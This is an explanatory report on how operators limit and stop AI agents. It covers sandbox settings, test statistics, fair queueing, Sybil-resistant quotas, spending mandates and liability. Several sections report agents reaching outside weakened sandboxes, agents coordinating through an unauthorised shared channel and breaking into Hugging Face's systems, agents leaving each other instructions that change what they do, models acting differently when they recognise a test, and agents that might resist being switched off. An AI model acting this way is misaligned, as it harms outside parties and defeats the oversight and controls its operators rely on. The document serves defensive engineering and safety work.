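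Anthropic warns that a Claude Code session left open for weeks can lag behind a new company policy. Requiring a minimum version stops an outdated copy from starting but does not close one that is already running. The operator should test an old session as well as a new one, or close all old sessions after an important change.

### Limits that fail silently

Many limits depend on a settings file, and a mistake in it may not produce an error message. Copilot's file controls settings such as which plugins developers may use and whether they can bypass approval prompts. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) extended these settings to more of its products, reasoning that any program outside the policy is a gap. On 25 September it added a validator for the file. According to Convective, GitHub explained that malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". A misplaced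 comma could therefore leave a company's limits unenforced.

A validator finds mistakes in form. If an administrator means to block `/finance/payroll` but types `/finance/payrol`, the file is still valid and the payroll folder stays open. The decoy test would reveal this mistake.

#### Failing open and failing closed

An enforcement point sometimes cannot check an agent's actions because a program is missing or a server is down. It fails open if the actions go ahead anyway, and fails closed if it blocks them.

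Claude Code's sandbox fails open by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. A developer at the keyboard may notice the warning, but nobody will read it when an agent works overnight on a server. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes the sandbox fail closed, so Claude Code refuses to run without it. The sandbox GitHub released for its Copilot app in September 2026 also fails closed, with an error message.

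The Claude Code option applies only when the sandbox cannot start. The documentation also describes a weaker mode, for use inside Docker containers, that considerably reduces security. In that mode the sandbox starts normally, so the option has no effect, and the operator has to attempt forbidden actions to find out what the sandbox still blocks.

If the check fails closed, an hour-long outage of the service that tracks a shared budget stops every agent for an hour. An operator can reduce this disruption by giving each harness a small emergency allowance. With ten agents and 20 credits each, an outage can lead to at most 200 credits of spending that the service does not track, provided that each harness keeps its own count and the agent cannot reset it. The allowance should not cover irreversible actions such as payments to strangers, which should wait until the service is back.

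### What a clean record supports

A scripted request to a server with fixed rules gives the same result each time, so one attempt per route and server is usually enough. Agents' behavior varies from run to run, so testing it requires repeated runs and statistics.

Suppose an agent completes *n* test runs without a breach. The 95 percent upper bound on its breach rate is the value of *p* for which such a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

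(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a breach, the 95 percent upper bound on its breach rate is about 1 percent, because an agent with that rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A 1 percent rate would mean an average of 100 breaches in 10,000 runs. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 clean runs are too few to show that.

If an agent completes *n* test runs without breaching a limit, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its breach rate is about 3/*n*. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean runs, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. A single breach in 300 runs raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

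The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs consist of 25 scenarios run 12 times each, and the agent always acts the same way in a given scenario, the test has produced only 25 independent results, and the bound is about 11 percent. Adding new scenarios is therefore usually more informative than repeating old ones.

The operator should also count how often the agent attempted the forbidden action. If it made no attempts in 300 runs, the test never exercised the enforcement point and provides no evidence that it works. If the agent made 40 attempts and all were refused, the enforcement point probably works on the routes the agent tried, but the agent is still repeatedly trying to break the rule.

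### Why agents may behave differently in a test

Testers can get more information from a limited number of runs by making the forbidden action tempting. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Anthropic's Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses. Something outside each sandbox would have helped the model finish its task. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, although they went on to misbehave much less often than earlier models.

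These rates show what an operator can expect if a sandbox has a hole with a useful object just beyond it. Most tasks do not present that combination, so the rates do not predict how often agents will leave a well-built sandbox. Operators can also use the tests to compare countermeasures. O’Rahilly and Kaviani described the sandbox and its rules to the model, checked actions before they ran, and gave the model tools to report weaknesses. Simple measures of this kind reduced reaching outside by up to 96 percent. After a reduction that large, a model that had reached outside in 100 of 300 cases would still do so in about four.

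Models may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The measured rate will be too low if an agent is more careful when it recognises a test, and too high if it takes risks because it treats its surroundings as a simulation. Real task descriptions, ordinary file names and realistic data reduce the difference, but the operator cannot be sure that no clues remain.

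Task difficulty matters a great deal when testing agents' limits. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI studied which tasks had led agents to communicate through an unauthorized channel. Of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity test, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may have been impossible. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in the channel. Agents were also more likely to take part when OpenAI gave them more room to reason. A test of short, solvable tasks would have missed most of this behavior.

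An operator's tests should include tasks that the agent cannot complete within its limits, such as one that depends on a missing file, and should let it work for as long as it could in real use. They should also involve as many agents as the real system, since testing one agent alone cannot reveal unauthorised coordination. Results for an older model may not apply to its successor. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication rose sharply during one training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the intrusion.

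### Four kinds of gap

Most of the gaps that remain after such tests fall into four groups, each with its own remedy.

A company can list the tool servers Copilot may use, but according to GitHub's documentation, the list does not apply to servers defined in a repository's own agent profile. GitHub suggests using a firewall to block the addresses those servers need. A firewall often helps with such gaps because it sits closer to the resource and applies to several routes at once.

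**A permitted route used for another purpose.** Suppose an agent is allowed to open support tickets with a software supplier, and it pastes a customer list into a ticket to illustrate a fault. The data then leaves the company through an approved form. Similarly, the agents in the UK institute's test used an internet connection meant for downloads to act against outsiders. After the upload through Claude Cowork's approved address, Anthropic concluded that approving an address in effect grants every function available there. An operator can list those functions and block the ones the task does not need. If that is impossible, the content the agent sends there has to be checked.

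Sandboxes can each pass their own test and still be connected through a shared service. Suppose twenty translation agents work in separate sandboxes but can all add entries to one glossary. An agent can leave a note there for the other 19, and a malicious entry can affect all of them. Each sandbox passes because the glossary is on its list of permitted services. The operator can find this gap by writing a marker from one sandbox and looking for it from another, and can close it by making the glossary read-only or giving every agent its own copy.

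Some enforcement mechanisms cannot express the rule they are meant to enforce. For example, a purchasing agent must not pay more than goods are worth, but the payment service can check the amount and the recipient without having any information about the goods' worth. Similarly, Schneider showed that a monitor watching one run cannot enforce certain rules at all. In the purchasing case, the operator can enforce a cruder rule, such as a maximum price for each product, or have a person decide. If neither is acceptable, the limit depends on the agent's cooperation, and the operator should record it that way.

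Gaps that might seem minor by themselves can also combine. For example, an unlisted route to a trusted service gives an agent access to every sandbox that depends on that service.

### The OpenAI incident

In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated through a shared internal service and reached systems outside the company. OpenAI's technical report and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describe several earlier points at which the company could have stopped them.

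| Date (2026) | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised channel, as well as forbidden internet access | Did not stop the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the agents | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| Late 4 July | The shared service failed after sustained heavy use by agents | Began an investigation on 5 July, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
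| 7–8 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed on a rebuilt service, and agents reached the internet again | Did not detect the new activity |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Did not detect the intrusion |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC | Began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

OpenAI connected the alert with the intrusion on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. By then Hugging Face had announced that someone had broken in. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the channel and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

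The channel had been visible since May. But in early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know how significant the communication was. The responders had repaired a faulty service, and the tests resumed two days later. Even when monitoring works, an alert can fail if the person who receives it is looking for a different kind of problem.

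OpenAI's immediate measures were drastic. It blocked the cybersecurity test from running, initially denied all outgoing network access to workloads of this type, and later removed the shared service from their environment. It also stopped all use and training of the internal model that had caused most of the damage. The longer-term changes it listed in August include:

- running high-risk code in virtual machines, with two independent layers of network controls
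- restricting outgoing connections to a small set of approved destinations, and isolating or replacing shared services that agents can reach
- testing its own defences regularly with AI models and automated probes, and setting decoys that raise an alarm
- monitoring models' written reasoning and tool use, with the goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces
- paging staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and expecting them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm
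- defining which behavior requires escalation and who may decide to stop a run
- penalising unsafe behavior more consistently during training

Several of these measures were still in development when OpenAI published the list, including tools to halt tests across the company and to end them automatically when nobody answers a page. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring by studying this incident. An alert would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the agents, which they did not do on 27 June.

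### Would ordinary isolation have been enough?

Observers disagree about whether this was mainly a failure of routine security engineering or a sign that isolation cannot hold such agents.

The case for routine engineering begins with OpenAI's lapses. Green (2026), a cryptographer whose main aim was to assess other people's arguments, points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that the company did nothing after the first sighting and rebuilt the failed service without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, argues that the real problem is that people cannot tell a good sandbox from a bad one. If so, better tests and standards would do more good than new theories about agents. OpenAI's response gives this view some support, because cutting off network access and removing a service are old techniques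 that were already available in May.

However, the agents used previously unknown flaws, for which no patch existed. The kernel flaw that Green mentions is a weaker example than it looks, because OpenAI dates its use to 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face, and describes that activity as separate. Patching the flaw sooner might have spared OpenAI some damage, but it would not have protected Hugging Face.

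Stronger isolation may not be enough either. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes an analysis by the security company Trail of Bits, which found that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills. This objection is serious because a virtual machine is the strongest common way to isolate agents on one computer. But according to the analysis, even an innocuous feature, such as a display, gives an agent more to attack. A virtual machine without unnecessary features might therefore contain agents better, and building one is an engineering task.

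Another objection is that if thousands of agents keep looking for a way out, they will probably find weaknesses that a few human testers missed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the intrusion primarily as a security issue, but now attributes it to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Training agents not to look for a way out reduces the burden on the sandbox but cannot replace it.

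Isolation is least helpful for agents that have to communicate. An operator can cut off a test agent's access to a package service, but an email assistant can't do its job without email. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), notes that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions that changed what the recipients did. He argues that personal agents could spread instructions through email and shared documents, like a computer worm.

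Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as ordinary engineering. Patching known flaws would not have prevented the intrusion, but designing the system on the assumption that agents might take over any service they could reach probably would have. That design would also have made some tasks slower or impossible. Security engineers have long recommended such designs, but few organisations build them for internal tests.

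In this case, the dates support the engineering side. More than six weeks passed between the first sighting and the intrusion, and stopping the tests during that time required no new technology. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This case doesn't settle the question for more capable agents or for those that need constant contact with the outside world. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had broken into real systems during tests. This could mean that the problem is hard or that several companies had neglected the same precautions.

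### The cost of a slow response

Suppose 200 agents each make two calls per second to a service they should not be using. Together they make 400 calls per second, or 24,000 per minute. The table shows how many calls they make before each response takes effect.

| Time until the calls stop | Calls made |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes, when the agents' credentials lapse | 120,000 |
| 30 minutes | 720,000 |
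| 1 hour | 1,440,000 |
| 5 hours 34 minutes | 8,016,000 |

The one-hour case is the slowest response that meets OpenAI's new targets, which allow 30 minutes to notify staff and another 30 for them to rule out a false alarm. The last row uses the time from OpenAI's alert on 19 July until responders began stopping the runs.

If the harness renews the five-minute credentials automatically until a person intervenes, the agents continue for the full 30 minutes and then for up to five more. The authorisation service should therefore stop renewals as soon as a serious alert arrives. The agents can then make at most 120,000 calls. If they received their credentials at different times, they make about 60,000, because the credentials have an average of two and a half minutes left.

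A rate limit reduces the damage done before anyone notices. With a shared bucket of 50 tokens that refills at 55 per second, the 200 agents could make at most 99,050 calls in 30 minutes, fewer than with five-minute credentials and no rate limit. A limit on the total number of calls reduces the damage further if the response takes hours.

Fast responses help most when harm builds up gradually, such as when an agent spends money, copies records or sends messages. They come too late to stop a single call that deletes a database.

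#### Pausing before anyone is sure

An automatic pause avoids the wait for a human decision but also stops agents after false alarms. If two false alarms a week each stop all 200 agents for 30 minutes, the agents lose 200 of their 33,600 weekly agent-hours, or about 0.6 percent. For most work, that is a small loss compared with 720,000 unauthorised calls. If false alarms come 20 times a day, the agents are paused for ten hours a day, and staff will soon switch off the automatic pause. To avoid this, the operator can pause only the agent that caused the alert, or reserve the automatic pause for the clearest signs of trouble.

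### Freezing, revoking and killing

An operator can stop an agent by freezing its processes, revoking its credentials or killing it. These measures stop different things.

| | Freezing | Revoking credentials | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | The agent's processes | New requests to services that check whether the credential is still valid | The agent's processes, permanently |
| What continues | Jobs already running on other services | Local work, and requests with any other credential | Jobs already running on other services |
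| Work in memory | Stays | Stays | Lost, unless someone saved a copy |
| After a false alarm | Resume from the same point | Issue a new credential | Start again or restore a saved copy |

Freezing an agent is usually the best first step, as it is when a budget runs out, and in an incident it also preserves the contents of memory for investigators. But a frozen agent's credentials remain valid, so if it has given a copy to another agent, that agent can keep using them.

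Revoking a credential disables every copy of it, as long as each service that accepts the credential checks whether it has been revoked. The agent keeps running, however, and may look for another way to finish its task. It may also have found or created other credentials that the operator has no record of.

Killing an agent is the safest of the three measures when the agent may have taken control of the machine, since it could then undo a freeze. In that case the operator should shut down the whole machine from outside, because the agent may also be able to interfere with an ordinary command to end its processes. If there is time, the operator can preserve the evidence by first disconnecting the machine from the network and saving a copy of its memory.

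In most cases the operator should freeze the agent and revoke its credentials at the same time, then save a copy and kill it. The operator should decide in advance whether to let an operation finish if interrupting it would damage shared data.

None of these measures removes what the agent has already created elsewhere. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Scheduled jobs, uploaded files and new sub-agents also need to be removed or disabled, and an operator can find them much faster if every object an agent creates is labelled with the agent's task number.

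The procedure for stopping agents also needs regular tests. In a drill, the operator starts harmless agents that call a test service, raises a false alert, and measures how long the service keeps receiving calls. The operator's dashboard may show every agent as stopped while a sub-agent on another machine is still calling the service.

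## Limiting agents that other people run

An operator's options for dealing with an agent depend on who runs it. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, distinguish three settings by how much governance the interacting agents share.

| Setting | Example | Enforcement points that remain | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation in charge | A company's own claims-processing agents | Harnesses, sandboxes, permissions, budgets, message brokers and servers | The organisation |
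| Several organisations under agreed rules | Sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace | Each seller's controls on its own agent, and the marketplace's accounts, quotas and suspensions | Each seller, and the marketplace |
| Open environment | Unknown agents visiting a public website | The website's servers, and any identity or payment service that both sides have chosen to use | The website's owner, and whoever runs those services |

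An operator can easily overlook agents in its system that other people control. For example, a company may run every agent in its support department, but a customer might use their own agent to write complaints. The company can limit how many complaints its servers accept, but not how many that agent writes.

Under agreed rules, a contract clause that requires sellers to cap their agents' use is at best a penalty-backed limit, while a quota on the marketplace's servers is mandatory. Reid and colleagues suggest that the shared platform also slow or pause everyone's activity when total use gets too high, and that it keep the thresholds secret so that agents cannot exploit them. However, honest participants can't adjust to a limit they don't know, so a marketplace could publish each seller's quota and hide only the emergency thresholds.

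In an open environment, nobody can order an agent run by someone else to slow down. Reid and colleagues doubt that voluntary restraint can protect a shared resource, because organisations whose agents hold back soon lose out to those whose agents don't. The best counterexample is the internet, which has relied largely on voluntary restraint for decades.

### How the internet avoided collapse

Computers send data over the internet in packets, which routers forward. A router that receives packets faster than it can forward them keeps them in a queue, and drops some when the queue is full. If the sender gets no acknowledgement for a packet in time, it sends the packet again.

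*Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (Nagle, 1984) described how this could go wrong. A large transfer fills the queues, so acknowledgements arrive late. The senders treat the delayed packets as lost and send more copies, which make the queues longer. Eventually the network uses much of its capacity to carry the same packets several times.

In October 1986 it happened. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, reported that the connection between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. He and Mike Karels responded by changing the software on the sending computers. The new software limits how many packets a sender may have on the way at once:

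1. The sender starts with one packet. When the acknowledgement arrives it sends two, then four, then eight.
2. Suppose a packet gets lost when 16 are on the way. On most paths, damage accounted for less than 1 percent of packets, so the sender assumes that the network is congested.
3. It records half of 16 as a safe level, goes back to one packet and doubles again until it reaches eight.
4. From there it adds only one packet per round trip (9, 10, 11) until the next loss.

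The sender climbs slowly and retreats sharply because a network is easy to overload and takes a long time to recover.

Jacobson tested the change with four computers that each sent a megabyte over the same link. Repeats fell from 4,000 of 11,000 packets with the old software to 89 of 8,281 with the new. But two of the computers still sent almost twice as fast as the others, at 8 kilobytes per second rather than 4.5, because of differences between the receiving computers. Jacobson concluded that senders can keep total traffic within the network's capacity, but that only the routers, where the traffic meets, have enough information to divide that capacity fairly.

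#### Making good behavior pay

A year before the collapse, *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* (Nagle, 1985) had shown that giving a router unlimited memory would not solve the problem. Each packet had a limited lifetime, 15 seconds by default. Under overload, packets would leave the router's long queue with about one second left. The next router would subtract that second and discard them, so nothing would get through. A web service with a very long queue has a similar problem if its clients give up before it answers them.

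Nagle traced the trouble to routers forwarding packets in order of arrival. The sender with the most packets then gets the largest share of the capacity, so every sender has a reason to send more. He considered three remedies. Senders can agree to behave well, but such agreements tend to break down as the group grows. An authority can order them to, but this works badly when good behavior is hard to define, as it is on a network. Nagle preferred to change the rules so that the best strategy for each sender is also good for the others. In his design, known as fair queueing, the router keeps a separate queue for every sender and takes one packet from each in turn.

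Suppose a link carries 100 packets per second. A polite sender halves its rate whenever it loses many packets, while a greedy one always sends 200 per second if it can. The table shows how many of each sender's packets get through, assuming that a router serving packets in order of arrival drops the same proportion from each sender.

| Polite sender sends | Greedy sender sends | Order of arrival: polite, greedy | Fair queueing: polite, greedy |
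|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 20, 80 | 50, 50 |
| 25 | 200 | 11, 89 | 25, 75 |
| 12.5 | 200 | 6, 94 | 12.5, 87.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

If a polite sender sends 50 packets per second and a greedy one sends 200 to a router that can forward 100, and the router serves packets in order of arrival, the polite sender at first gets 100 × 50/250 = 20 packets per second through. It halves its rate because of the losses, gets 11 through, and halves its rate again. The greedy sender gets the capacity that the polite one gives up. With fair queueing, each sender gets 50 packets per second through, so the polite sender loses nothing and has no reason to slow down. The greedy sender loses 150 of its 200 packets. It could cut its rate to 50 without getting any less through, and its packets would spend less time in the queue.

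Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989), in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*, corrected a flaw in this scheme, which gave more capacity to senders with longer packets. Their router imagines sending one bit from each queue in turn and counts the completed rounds, *R*. It gives each packet a finishing number

*F* = max(*F*₀, *R*) + *P*

where *P* is the packet's length, *F*₀ is the finishing number of the same sender's previous packet, and *R* is the count when the packet arrives. The router always sends the packet with the lowest number next. If one sender's packets are 1,000 bits long and another's are 250, the router sends about four of the short ones for every long one. A service that agents call could use the cost of each call as *P*.

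In one of their simulations, a greedy source sent packets at twice the link's capacity. When the router served packets in order of arrival, the two other senders were almost completely shut out. Under fair queueing, those two got their fair shares, and the greedy source got much less than its fair share because the router also counted the packets it dropped against that source. Another simulation mixed senders that used Jacobson's method with senders that used an older, less flexible one. Senders using the older method got more data through when routers served packets in order of arrival, but those using Jacobson's got more through under fair queueing.

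Fair queueing protects senders from each other, but it cannot stop them from wasting their own shares. When eight senders overloaded one router, all using the older method, the amount of useful data was 12 percent below the optimum even with fair queueing.

#### Why voluntary restraint lasted

Even so, the internet continued to rely mainly on the senders' software. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* reports that serious congestion still occurred in 1995, when Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, wrongly predicted that the growth of the web would bring the internet down.

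One reason is that the change was easy to introduce. According to Systems Approach, only a few operating systems needed it, a small community maintained them, and nothing inside the network had to change. After that, most computers came with the polite behavior, and users had to make a deliberate effort to be greedy.

The new software also helped whoever installed it, so senders had a reason to adopt it even if they didn't care about anyone else. In another of Jacobson's tests, a single transfer with the old software used only 7 of the 20 kilobytes per second available, because it kept sending packets that had already arrived. Starting slowly raised its speed to 16, even though the transfer spent its first two seconds building up speed.

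Some network researchers now suspect that senders rarely compete as directly as in the example above, because internet providers cap each customer's speed and many applications never try to fill a link. If so, the limits that providers enforce deserve part of the credit.

*Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* proposes that routers also restrict senders that do not cooperate. A router could look for traffic that exceeds what standard software would send, does not slow down when the router drops more packets, or takes an excessive share of bandwidth at busy times. An operator could test unknown agents similarly by refusing a tenth of their calls and checking which ones slow down.

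Some of these conditions hold for agents. A few companies write the most popular harnesses, so a default of waiting longer after each refusal could spread quickly. An agent that wastes fewer calls on a busy service also benefits its own user. But users can change how persistent their agents are by editing a prompt or open-source code, and when thousands of agents are trying to buy the same concert tickets, an agent that waits gains nothing by waiting.

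### robots.txt and what replaced trust in it

The robots.txt convention dates from 1994 and applies to crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages. Before visiting a site, a crawler should fetch the site's robots.txt file from a fixed address, find the rules that apply to it, and skip the pages they list. According to RFC 9309, the 2022 standard for the convention, these rules are not a form of access authorisation. A crawler that ignores them can still fetch the pages, so robots.txt is a cooperative limit.

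Robots.txt also lacks the main advantage of Jacobson's method, which is that senders who slow down on a congested link lose fewer of their own packets. A crawler that obeys robots.txt gets fewer pages and little in return beyond goodwill. Some companies also argue that the file covers only crawlers, not agents that fetch a single page because a user asked for it.

In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues ran controlled experiments with different robots.txt rules on their university's websites and examined 40 days of server logs, which included 130 bots that gave their names. Bots obeyed strict rules less often than lenient ones, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely fetched the file. The study covered only one university's sites, and some bots may have given another company's name, so the results don't reliably rank companies.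 They do suggest that robots.txt is least effective for the site owners who most want to keep crawlers out.

Many website owners now enforce their own rules. They block visitors by name or network address, limit requests from each address, require a login, or make the visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before it gets the page. In July 2025, Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It also started testing a system that charges crawlers for each page.

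Blocking by name stops only crawlers that give their real name. A limit on each network address is harder to avoid, but an agent's operator can rent thousands of addresses.

### Why quotas fail when identities are cheap

If a service gives every account 100 free calls a day, an agent with *k* accounts gets 100*k*. Fair queueing has the same weakness. When one party has *k* identities, *n* others have one each, and all of them always have packets waiting, that party gets

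*k*/(*k* + *n*)

of the capacity. If the greedy sender in the earlier example uses four addresses, it has four of the five queues and gets 80 of the 100 packets per second. That is exactly what it had before the router introduced fair queueing. Nagle noticed this in 1985 but set it aside as a security problem.

In 2002, John Douceur named such tricks Sybil attacks. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a large system cannot rule them out under realistic conditions. Reid and colleagues describe a recent case, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, which would average 88 agents per person. Running 88 agents is not necessarily an attack, but a per-agent quota would let their owner use 88 times as much as someone with one agent.

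A false identity is worth creating when the extra quota is worth more than the identity costs. An operator can therefore make identities more expensive, charge for use so that extra identities bring no extra quota, or apply each quota per principal rather than per identity.

#### Signed identity

A signature stops one agent from using another's name. In Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard for this, the agent's operator creates a private key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key at a web address it controls. The operator's software signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. The website can then give that operator a quota that an impostor cannot use up.

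But anyone can create more keys, so signatures alone do not prevent Sybil attacks. They help when a service treats known and unknown visitors differently. Suppose a service can handle 600 calls per second and reserves 500 for operators it has checked. All unknown agents share the other 100, so an attacker with a thousand new keys can take at most 100 calls per second. The attacker can still crowd out honest newcomers, because the service lets unknown agents in without checking them.

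A more ambitious system would let agents carry certificates that any service could verify. Reid and colleagues consider the underlying standards mature, but in August 2026 they found no widely trusted organisation that issues such certificates to agents. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free certificates automatically. A Let's Encrypt certificate proves only control of a web address, though, and one person can own hundreds of addresses. A similar service for agents would prevent impersonation but would not reveal how many agents belong to the same person.

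Withdrawing a certificate is also difficult when many unconnected services accept it. Certificates that expire quickly solve this, but an agent that runs for months must keep renewing them. In February 2026, NIST in the United States took an early step towards common practice by publishing a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software agents and asking for comments.

#### Deposits

A service can require a deposit for each identity and keep it if the agent misbehaves. If the deposit is $10, an attacker with 1,000 identities needs $10,000. But if the service returns the money after 30 days, the attacker loses only about $41 in interest, at 5 percent a year. The deposit deters the attacker only if the service is likely to detect the abuse and keep the money. The service also needs fair rules for keeping deposits, because a service that profits from keeping them has a reason to find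 fault.

#### Payment for each call

When every call costs the same, an operator saves no money by splitting calls among a thousand identities. At a tenth of a cent per page, a person whose agent reads 50 pages pays 5 cents, and a company that copies ten million pages pays $10,000. This resembles Nagle's idea of making good behavior advantageous, because wasteful calls cost the agent's principal money.

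If a website charges for automated access but gives each visitor a free allowance, an operator can avoid paying by creating new identities. Without the allowance, web archives and academic researchers may have to stop collecting pages, while a wealthy company can still take as many as it wants. The site's owner can exempt some visitors from paying, but then has to check who they are.

#### Accounting by principal

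The most direct remedy is to give each principal one quota, however many agents it runs, but it is hard to decide who should count as a principal. Demers and colleagues faced the same question in 1989 when they studied how routers should divide network capacity. If routers gave each program an equal share, people would start more programs. If they gave each computer an equal share, a file server with hundreds of users would get the same share as one person's computer. They chose to give a share to each pair of sender and receiver, and acknowledged that a malicious sender could still take capacity from others by sending to many receivers. They also suggested giving some users larger shares, but called the politics of assigning them "truly vexing".

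A hospital with 5,000 staff needs a larger agent quota than a hobbyist, but a quota based on size requires proof of size. A quota for each company also fails if someone can register 50 companies cheaply.

Reid and colleagues propose giving each individual at most one root credential and binding all of that person's agents to it. But if every service received the same credential, the services could combine their records and track one person's agents from a job search to a medical question.

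Cryptography can reduce this risk. The person's device holds a secret number *x* that an issuer has certified once. For each service, the device computes

pseudonym = *H*(*x*, name of service)

where *H* is a function that nobody can reverse. It also proves that the issuer has certified *x*, without revealing *x*. One person then always has the same pseudonym at one service, which is enough for a quota, but has unrelated pseudonyms elsewhere. This doesn't stop people from selling or lending their credentials, and it does not help those who lack the documents that the issuer requires.

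All these checks make the web less open, because people have been able to read most of it without an account, a payment or proof of identity. An owner whose main problem is overload should therefore first try fair queueing and a shared cap for unknown visitors. Identity checks are easier to justify for scarce goods such as tickets or appointments, where one operator with a thousand false identities could take everything.

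### Signed limits on spending

When an agent shops for someone, the seller needs to know whether the buyer really authorised the purchase, and the buyer needs a limit that the agent can't exceed. A spending mandate, a statement of what the agent may buy that the buyer signs in advance, can serve both purposes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which the company announced in September 2025, uses such mandates. In simplified form, a purchase could go like this:

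1. Ana tells her agent to buy a train ticket to Vienna for Friday, for no more than 80 euros. Her phone shows these terms and signs them after she confirms. The agent does not have the signing key.
2. The agent finds a ticket for 72 euros. The railway signs an offer with the exact train and price, so neither side can change it later.
3. The agent sends both documents with the payment request.
4. Ana's bank or its payment network checks the signatures, the price and the expiry date. It refuses the payment if anything is outside the mandate.

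The limit is mandatory only if whoever controls the money checks the mandate before paying. If only the seller checks it, a dishonest seller can ignore the limit. As with a shared budget, the bank must check the mandate and mark it as used in one atomic step. Otherwise, the agent could use the same mandate to buy two tickets.

Payment companies are already building systems to recognise purchases made by agents. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for some cards from two banks, and lets the seller, the seller's bank and the buyer's bank recognise that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe introduced comparable systems over the same period. Recognising an agent is useful for quotas and disputes, but it does not by itself show that the purchase matched the buyer's wishes.

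A mandate also can't prevent a bad purchase within its terms. If Ana's agent buys a ticket for a slow night train for 79 euros, the purchase passes every check. If she withdraws the mandate just after the agent has used it, the seller may already have acted on the sale. Reid and colleagues point out that once a deal has crossed the boundary between two organisations, neither can reverse it alone. They recommend agreeing on cancellation periods and requiring a person to approve large purchases.

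### Holding the principal liable

Sometimes no server can stop the harm. Suppose a hotel's agent books 400 restaurant tables under different names so that guests always have a choice, and most of the tables stay empty. Each restaurant receives a few ordinary bookings and has no reason to refuse them. The remaining option is to make someone pay for the damage.

Penalising an agent would achieve little. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that fines and prison deter people because people care about money and freedom, while agents by default do not explicitly value either. Designing agents to value them could make matters worse, because an agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off. Penalties therefore have to fall on the people and companies responsible for the agent.

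But several parties usually share that responsibility. In the restaurant case, they include the hotel, the company that sold it the agent and the developer of the model. Kolt suggests asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The hotel could have noticed 400 bookings for 60 guests. The seller could have capped unconfirmed bookings for all its customers. The developer probably has the most money, but it may not have known about this use.

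Existing law on human agents offers a partial guide. Kolt cites the American rule that a principal is liable for harm caused by its own negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent, and suggests a comparable rule for AI. Such a rule would prevent a company from reducing its liability by supervising less, which it could do if liability depended only on how closely it controlled the agent.

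The rule for human agents covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this restriction suits AI agents, whose behavior is hard to predict. Dropping the restriction would protect victims better, but it would also make small companies pay for failures they could not realistically have anticipated. A rule that expects more care from specialised agents could discourage the largest developers from building them and leave the work to companies with fewer resources.

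Kolt also doubts whether principals can supervise their agents well enough. Agents work faster and in greater numbers than people can follow, and some of their decisions, such as how to run a shop, are hard to judge even afterwards. Other AI systems could monitor them, but those systems can fail in the same ways. Monitoring only identifies a problem, and somebody still has to act on it. Switching an agent off may disrupt important work that depends on it, or may be difficult if the agent resists.

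These are good reasons not to rely on liability where a technical limit is possible. They are weaker reasons to give up on supervision, since counting open bookings would have been enough to catch the hotel's agent.

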